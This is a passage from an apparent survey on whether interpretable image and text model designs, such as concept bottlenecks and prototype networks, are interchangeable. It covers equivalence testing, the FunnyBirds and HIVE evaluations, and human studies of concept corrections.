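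| Failures | Whether the same conditions cause the same errors in both | Someone who plans for unusual cases |

Two equally accurate models can make different predictions. If each is right in 90% of cases and they are never wrong on the same case, they disagree 20% of the time.

Models can also reach the same prediction for different reasons. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained sets of ten bottleneck models to be accurate but differ in their concept scores. One model recognised a beaver mainly by the absence of features such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied partly on chewing teeth and small size. On photographs of faces, ten models with similar accuracy differed in fairness. The gap between two groups of people in the share of true cases detected ranged from 0.1 to 5.9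 percentage points.

Additive models with correlated inputs have the same problem. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) nevertheless concludes that when two fitting procedures disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one hasn't finished training. That conclusion seems too strong when inputs are highly correlated, because several sets of curves can then be equally accurate.

Researchers comparing how designs respond to interventions should set concepts to wrong values as well as correct ones, as in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025). If a model doesn't use its concepts to make predictions, neither will affect its accuracy.

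Two designs can also fail in the same situation for different reasons, and so need different repairs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) examines concept models that classify artificial robots when a concept is missing. A separate classifier could recover the missing information from a concept embedding model's features with 99% accuracy, but the model itself made little use of it. In ProbCBM, a bottleneck that represents uncertainty about its concepts, the internal lists for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical for a concept the model couldn't recognise, so a user's correction could hardly affect the answer.

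These grades aren't ordered from weakest to strongest. A doctor might catch as many errors with a curve as with a short rule, although the two explanations look nothing alike. Conversely, two designs might give the same main reason, but one that lists it among 500 concepts would help the doctor less than one that lists it among 5.

### Replacement in one direction

Suppose one bottleneck gives "black wings" a score of 0.83 and another gives only yes or no. Rounding turns 0.83 into a yes, so the first bottleneck can replace the second for a user who wants a yes or no. But nobody can recover 0.83 from a yes, so the second can't replace the first for a user who wants to review the least certain scores.

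Which design can replace the other can depend on the purpose. In the earlier example of leakage, setting a raven's soft score for "black wings" to 1 changed the answer to crow. A user who mainly wants reliable corrections might therefore accept yes-or-no concepts in place of soft scores, but not the reverse.

### Two routes to the same answer

A definition of interpretability published in August 2025 provides a starting point for comparing designs. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same answer. On one route, the model computes its output, which is then put into the user's terms. On the other, the inputs are put into the user's terms and the user works out the answer. If *m* is the model, *h* is the user's reasoning and *τ* is the translation, the condition for every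 input *x* is:

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*))

Their example is a function with two yes-or-no inputs that describe a picture of a digit. *X*₁ translates to "one", *X*₂ to "red", and the output to "even".

| Picture | *X*₁ ("one") | *X*₂ ("red") | Model's output ("even") | User's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Not a one, so it is a zero, which is even |
| A 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not a one, so it is a zero, which is even |
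| A 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | A one, which is odd |

For the 0 in another colour, the model computes 1, which translates as "even: yes". Translating first gives "one: no, red: no", from which the user also concludes that the digit is even. The two routes also give the same result for each of the other two pictures.

However, the table leaves out a red 1, so the function could be "not a one, or red". This fits all three rows but outputs 1 for a red 1. The user knows that 1 is odd, so the two routes would disagree on that picture.

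A complete check therefore has to cover every combination of input values. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so *D* inputs have 2^*D*. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Barbiero and colleagues propose checking concepts instead of pixels. If the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check. This works only if the concepts contain all the information the task needs and the translation preserves their meaning. Checking each combination individually also requires a short list, since the 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model have more combinations than the 100 pixels do. With a list that long, a complete check is feasible only if the composition map is simple, such as a linear map, in which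 112 weights and a constant determine a species' total for every combination.

### From the definition to a test

The same framework allows a second model to take the user's place, although Barbiero and colleagues leave the search for suitable translations between models to future work. Suppose that one design computes concepts *g*(*x*) and turns them into a prediction with *f*, while the other uses *g*′ and *f*′. A comparison then has three parts:

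1. The concept scores should match: *τ*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*x*).
2. The predictions should match: *τ*(*f*(*g*(*x*))) = *f*′(*g*′(*x*)).
3. The responses should match for any concept values *c* that a user might set: *τ*(*f*(*c*)) = *f*′(*τ*(*c*)).

Checking how both designs respond to a user's changes is necessary because a user can set combinations of concepts that never occur in the data. Suppose that every yellow-billed bird in the data has a brown back and no other bird does. One design identifies the species from the bill and the other from the back. Both give the same concept scores and the same species for every photograph. But if a birdwatcher changes "yellow bill" to no, only the first design's answer changes.

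Researchers can generate many such tests with interchange interventions. They run a model on one input, record the value of an internal unit and insert that value while the model processes another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a score for how well a network matches a simpler algorithm: the proportion of these swaps after which both give the same output. If the two inputs are always identical, the swaps change nothing and the score only measures how often the outputs agree without intervention. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that gets every answer right but doesn't match its algorithm on some swaps. Researchers could use the same score to compare two designs.

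The translation has to be simple, and researchers should choose it before the test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which of two people received something, and the match held in 100% of swaps.

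Interventions are easier to match between designs with named concepts, because "yellow bill" in one can correspond to "yellow bill" in the other. Prototypes need a looser match. For example, setting "yellow bill" to 0 in a concept bottleneck model might correspond to deleting every prototype that shows a yellow bill. If researchers can't find a reasonable match, they can still compare the designs' predictions, benefits to people and failures, but not their responses to interventions.

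### Variation between copies of one design

Even two copies of the same design can give different explanations. Training usually starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. As a baseline, Feng and colleagues trained ten concept bottlenecks that differed only in their seeds and kept those with nearly the lowest error. They then combined the ten most important concepts from each remaining copy into one list. If the copies had agreed, the list would have had 10 entries, but it had 43 for animals, 36 for CIFAR-10 and 51 for birds. Some of this variation may come from near-ties in importance, or from SHAP, the post-hoc method they used to measure importance.

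Sparse autoencoders, which FaCT uses to learn its concepts, also vary with the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of a language model with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. But comparing features one by one can exaggerate the difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually, and different seeds often divide the same underlying structure in different ways.

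Researchers can measure this variation in other families too. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) measures it in additive models by training 100 copies and calculating the standard deviation of each curve. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends comparing the explanations of prototype networks across different starting weights and orders of the training data.

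Such measurements provide a baseline for comparing designs. If retraining a design typically replaces four of its ten main concepts, and switching to another design also replaces four, the switch changes the explanations no more than retraining does. Someone who needs the explanations to stay the same after every update couldn't rely on either design.

### A test procedure

A fair test of interchangeability would have these steps:

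1. State the purpose, the measure, the direction of replacement and the largest acceptable loss before collecting any results.
2. Give both designs the same data, backbone and tuning budget, so that these can't explain a difference.
3. Train several copies of each design with different seeds.
4. Match the interventions by meaning, and try both correct and wrong values.
5. Measure what the purpose requires on new cases, including unusual ones. If the purpose is to help people, this means testing people.
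6. Compare the difference with the margin, using an equivalence test.

An equivalence test is necessary because an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence of a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean that the difference is negligible, or that the data are too few or too variable to detect a difference. The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the usual 5% level, it establishes equivalence only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

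In an invented example, people use explanations from design A to predict its outputs and get 71% right, while with design B they get 68% right. The difference is 3 points, with a 90% interval from −2 to 8, and the researchers had chosen a margin of 5 points.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But it extends beyond the margin of 5, so the test doesn't show equivalence either, and people might do 8 points worse with B. At the lower end, people would do 2 points worse with A, which is within the margin. If the researchers had planned to test only that direction, they could conclude that A can replace B for this purpose, but not that B can replace A. Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) describes this one-sided version, which drops one of the two limits.

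With seven times as much data and the same averages, the interval would shrink to about 1.1 to 4.9. The difference would then be statistically significant, but the designs would also be equivalent within the margin. Tomek and colleagues describe such a result as a real difference too small to matter in practice.

### How many copies to train

Testing more people or images doesn't compensate for training too few copies. If everyone in the invented example saw the same copy of A and the same copy of B, the result might not apply to other copies. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, therefore count each training run as one observation. They estimate the number of runs that each method needs as:

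runs ≥ 2*s*²(1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ *δ*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the margin. The two constants correspond to a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the methods are equal.

They applied this to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The average AUCs differed by less than 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but the test didn't establish equivalence. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. With *s* = 0.008, the formula gives 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. This number is very uncertain because *s* was estimated from only four runs. The plausible range was 4 to 3,542 runs. Halving the margin would require about four times as many runs.

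The margin should depend on the practical consequences of a loss. Knopov and Shvai chose 0.01 because they thought a smaller gain would not justify a more complicated training method. They acknowledge that the original study set this margin only when analysing the results. Fixing it earlier is safer, because someone who has seen an interval of −2 to 8 can make the designs "equivalent" by choosing a margin of 9.

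### Results that would refute interchangeability

For a purpose that depends on the property in question, any of these results would count against interchangeability:

- The whole interval lies beyond the margin, for example from 6 to 12 points with a margin of 5.
- The same correction changes one design's answer but not the other's, clearly more often than it does between copies of one design.
- The designs give different main reasons for the same prediction, again more often than copies do.
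- One design fails under conditions that hardly affect the other, such as a missing concept or a new background.
- Two inputs with identical concept scores lead to different outputs in one design, while the other guarantees that this can't happen.

An interval of −2 to 8 leaves the question open. Refuting a claim doesn't always require an experiment. In their Standard Interpretable Model, Barbiero and colleagues point out that mathematical analysis can disprove a claim about a model's formal properties. A user study can disprove the claim that people can predict its behaviour.

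If two designs differ greatly in accuracy, one can't replace the other for most purposes, but equal accuracy is weak evidence that it can. Accuracy is an average over cases and doesn't measure what the readable units mean or how the model responds to corrections. An opaque network can match the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model, but it can't replace that model for a doctor who wants to correct a concept.

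Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that similarly accurate models can use different algorithms. They built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. To compare two models, their test checks whether one model's internal features are closer to those of a variant with the same algorithm or to those of the other model. A score of 1 means the test can't tell the two models' algorithms apart, and 0 means it always can. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. Because the test compares internal features,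 it can't show whether two readable designs would be equally useful to a person.

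## Experiments that compare several families

A fair test of whether two designs are interchangeable uses the same data and backbone for both and sets in advance how much their results may differ. Most experiments that include several families were meant to rank explanations instead. Their results can still be evidence against substituting one family for another, and some show how much a ranking depends on choices unrelated to the designs.

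### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds because nobody can remove the beak from a photograph of a real bird without changing anything else. Each of the 50 species has a different combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen from 26 available parts. The researchers removed random parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak is not new to the network.

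To find out how much each part mattered, they removed it and recorded how far the network's score for the species fell. They also converted every explanation into an importance for each part, usually by adding up the highlighted pixels inside it. Three grades from 0 to 1 compare the two:

- **Completeness** is high if the highlighted parts are enough to preserve the prediction, removing them changes it, and the explanation leaves out parts that don't matter.
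- **Correctness** is high if the explanation ranks the parts in the same order as the actual falls in score. It equals (1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2, where *ρ* is the rank correlation.
- **Contrast** is high if explanations for two different species each emphasise the parts belonging to that species.

Suppose removing the beak matters most, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet, and an explanation swaps the first two. Then the rank correlation is 0.9 and the correctness is 0.95. Random importances would have an average correctness of 0.5.

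Hesse and colleagues graded 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. Besides B-cos networks and ProtoPNet, they included BagNet, which resembles an additive model with image patches as inputs: it classifies small patches separately and adds up the evidence. They also applied post-hoc methods to ordinary networks, including Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's late layers. The last two rows of the table are later corrections.

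| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, as first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet, after a correction to the code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
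| ProtoPNet, corrected, with similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The B-cos network and the ordinary ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients have almost the same average score, but the B-cos explanation is better at ranking the parts, while Integrated Gradients is better at telling species apart. Someone who needs to know why the network chose one species over another would get a worse explanation from the B-cos network, at least on these birds.

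The backbone also has a large effect. Grad-CAM averaged 0.86 on an older network, VGG16, and 0.69 on ResNet-50. That difference is twice the gap between BagNet and the B-cos network, so a comparison of two families on different backbones is weak evidence of how the families differ.

### An error in the prototype score

ProtoPNet's original correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52. Its explanations appeared to rank the parts closer to reverse order than to the correct order, which is worse than guessing. Hesse and colleagues attributed the low score to poor localisation and to similarities that make no sense to people.

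In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) traced most of the problem to a programming error in the published code for the ProtoPNet experiment. Fixing the error raised correctness to 0.75 without any change to the network.

They also objected to how the benchmark converts prototypes into part importances. The original method fills each prototype's box with its highest similarity value. In one example, a box covered almost the whole bird, so the eyes received an importance of 333 even though their value in the underlying similarity map was 0. Using the maps instead of the boxes raised correctness again, to 0.83, higher than for any of the 24 original combinations. Completeness fell slightly, because large boxes had included nearly every part that mattered.

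Applying the benchmark's formula to the corrected grades gives ProtoPNet an average of 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with maps. It is still behind BagNet and the B-cos network overall, but it is ahead of the B-cos network on correctness, where the original results appeared to show it behind.

The prototypes' meaning remains doubtful after the correction. Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 matches and found that the image patch and the prototype shared a kind of part in only 510 of them. About a quarter of the patches touched no part of the bird. This finding probably stands, because it relies on the same boxes as the completeness grades, which hardly changed after the correction.

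### Later scores on the same birds

The uncorrected figure is still in use. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.73 for its prototype network and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. Against the corrected figures, its lead would shrink to 0.04 with boxes and disappear with similarity maps.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, report a score of 0.92 for ProtoFM, a prototype network that beats all 24 of the original combinations, including BagNet. This moves the prototype family from last to first among the designs built to be interpretable. But ProtoFM uses DINOv2, a large image model pretrained on a vast collection of pictures, while the original ProtoPNet used ResNet-50, so it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the improvement comes from the prototypes.

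The same researchers gave PIPNet a contrast score of zero. Schlinge and colleagues had judged PIPNet the most interpretable of three prototype networks, and its prototypes were also the best in this comparison at consistently matching one kind of part. Guessing would score about 0.5 on contrast, so a zero probably means that the explanations for the two species gave the relevant parts equal importance, which the metric counts as a failure. PIPNet could replace another prototype network for someone who wants recognisable parts, but these results count against using it to find which parts distinguish two species.

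### Trust in wrong predictions

Unlike FunnyBirds, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on people. Its 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 participants each (950 in total), compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, mainly on photographs of real birds. Participants did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. The last row covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

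| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right species out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. But the experiment had no group without explanations, because participants would have had nothing to judge if they had seen a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation. The results therefore show that participants missed most errors even with explanations, but not that the explanations made them more trusting.

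A useful explanation should make people believe correct predictions more often than wrong ones. The difference was 20 points for ProtoPNet, 18 for BagNet, 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. In the second task, where participants had to find the right species, Grad-CAM was far ahead. But when the network was wrong, participants found the right species in only 26% of cases with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet, and guessing would give 25%. So Grad-CAM could replace BagNet for picking out a correct answer, but the results give no reason to prefer it for catching errors.

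The order also reversed from birds to ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects, where participants believed 55% of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 64% with BagNet. With 50 people per study, either gap could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues were looking for differences between designs and set no margin within which two designs would count as equivalent. BagNet and ProtoPNet differ by 4 points in participants' belief in wrong predictions, but participants varied so much that the 90% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 15 points, which is too wide to show equivalence even within 10 points. By the sample-size formula that Knopov and Shvai apply to training runs, a margin of 10 points would require about 180 people per design, and a margin of 5 points about 720.

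HIVE's results also differ from the original FunnyBirds results, in which BagNet has the highest average. In HIVE, people using BagNet chose the right species less often than people using Grad-CAM or ProtoPNet. The two experiments used different images and networks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a design's automatic score is a poor guide to what people can do with it. Within HIVE, three automatic measures of how well Grad-CAM located the object were almost unrelated to participants' confidence in the predictions.

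### Concepts, corrections and heat maps

Neither experiment included a concept bottleneck. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested bottlenecks with two groups in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions, and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model.

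The blackjack players saw the advice alone, the advice with concept scores, or the scores with sliders for correcting them. A fourth version added saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels. Each version was tested with a 99% accurate model and an 81% accurate one, making eight groups of about 13 people.

Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. Some of the added trust was misplaced. Many participants also made no corrections. Five of the 12 doctors never used the sliders, and neither did 29 of the 52 players who had them. The large gains that Koh and colleagues obtained with a simulated expert may therefore not carry over to real users.

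Furby and colleagues report that concept scores had a similar effect on accuracy with or without sliders. With 13 people per group, a useful difference could easily go unnoticed, so this isn't evidence that the two versions are interchangeable. Participants saw saliency maps only in addition to concepts, so the study can't show whether one could replace the other. In the earlier work that Furby and colleagues reviewed, concept explanations did worse than other kinds when people had to discover a model's biases or predict its output.

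In a study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, volunteers rated FaCT's concepts above B-cos channels. The volunteers did not use either to predict or correct anything, so their ratings are evidence that people prefer FaCT's concepts, but not that one can replace the other.

### X-rays, text and graphs

Most of this evidence comes from images of birds. Turbé and colleagues provide a rare comparison on several kinds of image, using the same frozen backbone for ProtoFM and an ordinary linear classifier. The linear classifier is accurate but has no readable units.

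| Images | Measure | ProtoFM | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Accuracy | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| Cars | Accuracy | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Chest x-rays | AUC | 0.861 | 0.884 |

The prototype network does worse than the linear classifier on birds and x-rays but better on cars. It may do better on cars because it trains an extra layer between the backbone and the prototypes, which the linear classifier doesn't have. Even with only two designs, then, the ranking depends on the kind of image. For x-rays, the only earlier evidence is Koh and colleagues' comparison of concept accuracy in a bottleneck network and a self-explaining network.

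For text, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a careful way to compare methods. Participants first classified texts unaided, then used one method's explanation to predict the model's output. The researchers chose 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles on which every method was 80 to 90% accurate. Large differences in the methods' accuracy therefore can't explain differences in people's predictions. But with 20 texts in a set, each answer changes a participant's score by 5 percentage points, which is too coarse to detect small losses.

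Several families have versions for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Ji and colleagues classify these versions by structure rather than testing them on common data. A ranking of families on bird images gives no basis for predicting their ranking on x-rays, text or graphs.

### Tests that favour certain designs

A common metric requires explanations in the same form, which some methods fit better than others. FunnyBirds requires an importance score for every part, which suits maps of pixel contributions. LIME, as used there, marks regions only as important or unimportant, so it scored zero for both correctness and contrast. It averaged about 0.3 despite a completeness of about 0.9. The zeros result from the form of LIME's explanations rather than errors in them. Similarly, ProtoPNet scored higher when maps replaced its boxes. Hesse and colleagues caution that comparisons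 between types of explanation are not entirely fair.

A concept bottleneck might have the opposite advantage, because its readable units could be the same bird parts that the benchmark scores. A designer could train one on the 26 parts and use each concept's contribution as the importance of that part.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tests whether a network's evidence for a part comes from that part, by showing the network each marked region with no information from the rest of the image. On bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 points for two networks that discover parts, by 40 and 48 points for the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer, and by 82 points for ProtoViT. The paper also introduces its own network, which passes the test by design because it processes each part separately.

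The test is still fair, because a picture with a marked region suggests that the evidence came from that region, and the test checks whether it did. Some of the loss may have occurred because the networks had never seen isolated regions, but retraining them on such regions recovered only part of it. The result is good evidence that these networks can't replace a network with isolated parts for a user who relies on the marked regions. The test didn't measure whether people find the isolated parts easier to understand.

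One way to compare families whose explanations take different forms is to give people the same task with each and measure how well they do it. For example, people can be asked to choose the right species out of four using either a heat map or a set of prototypes, and nobody has to convert one into the other. Researchers still have to decide what to show, however. Kim and colleagues found in pilot studies that ProtoTree's ten decisions were overwhelming, so they showed participants only the last two as choices. They also hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights.

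Davoodi and colleagues object that hiding these values and sorting the prototypes by species misrepresents how such networks reach a decision. Showing people too little information handicaps a design, but their own test had the opposite weakness, because it showed numbers that could let people solve the task without the explanation.

The choice of task also affects which families an experiment favours or can test. Blackjack players can correct a concept score but not a heat map, so a test of corrections favours concept bottlenecks. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 participants which of four marked regions in a new image matched a learned concept. That task works for concepts and prototypes that have a location in the image, but not for a curve or a formula.

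The same problem arises when a language model replaces the people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict a classifier's outputs. Unless the researchers disguised the class names, the model's scores with concept explanations overlapped strongly with its scores without them. A test like this could make any two families look interchangeable, because the language model can predict the outputs without using either family's explanations.

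### Grades tested and pairs left out

The table sets each study against the grades of substitution.

| Study | Designs compared | Closest grade | Could it have shown equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues, corrected by Opłatek and colleagues | BagNet, B-cos, ProtoPNet, post-hoc methods | Answer to the user's question (which parts mattered) | No: one selected copy of each network and no margin |
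| Kim and colleagues | BagNet, two prototype networks, Grad-CAM | Benefit to a person | No: no margin, and too few people for a margin of 5 or 10 points |
| Furby and colleagues | Concept bottlenecks with and without corrections and saliency maps | Benefit to a person | No: it found no significant gain, with about 13 people per group |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Learned concepts, B-cos channels | None: ratings of clarity | No: it tested for a difference and found one |
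| Turbé and colleagues | Prototypes, linear classifier | None: accuracy doesn't show whether predictions agree | No: no margin |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | Prototype and part-based networks | Answer to the user's question (which region supplied the evidence) | No: but it could refute substitution, and did |

None of these studies applied matching corrections to two families and compared the responses.

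Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks are both obvious choices for identifying birds, but no study in the table compares them. Colamonaco and colleagues came closest, but their prototype model was itself a bottleneck. The table also includes no additive models with a curve for each input and no weight-sparse networks, so it has no comparison of either family with any other. Other researchers may have made some of these comparisons.

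FunnyBirds could be used to compare several families, since every image comes with a complete list of its parts. A bottleneck could learn the parts as concepts, and a prototype network could learn from the same images. Accuracy on real bird photographs would be a worse basis for comparison. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that classifiers given the true concepts identify only about 37% of birds, while published bottlenecks typically exceed 70%. Those concept labels must describe individual photographs, because labels set by majority vote for each species would give most species a unique code, which a classifier could use to identify them. If a bottleneck and a prototype network both reached 75% on these photographs, about half of the bottleneck's accuracy would come from something other than the human-readable concepts.
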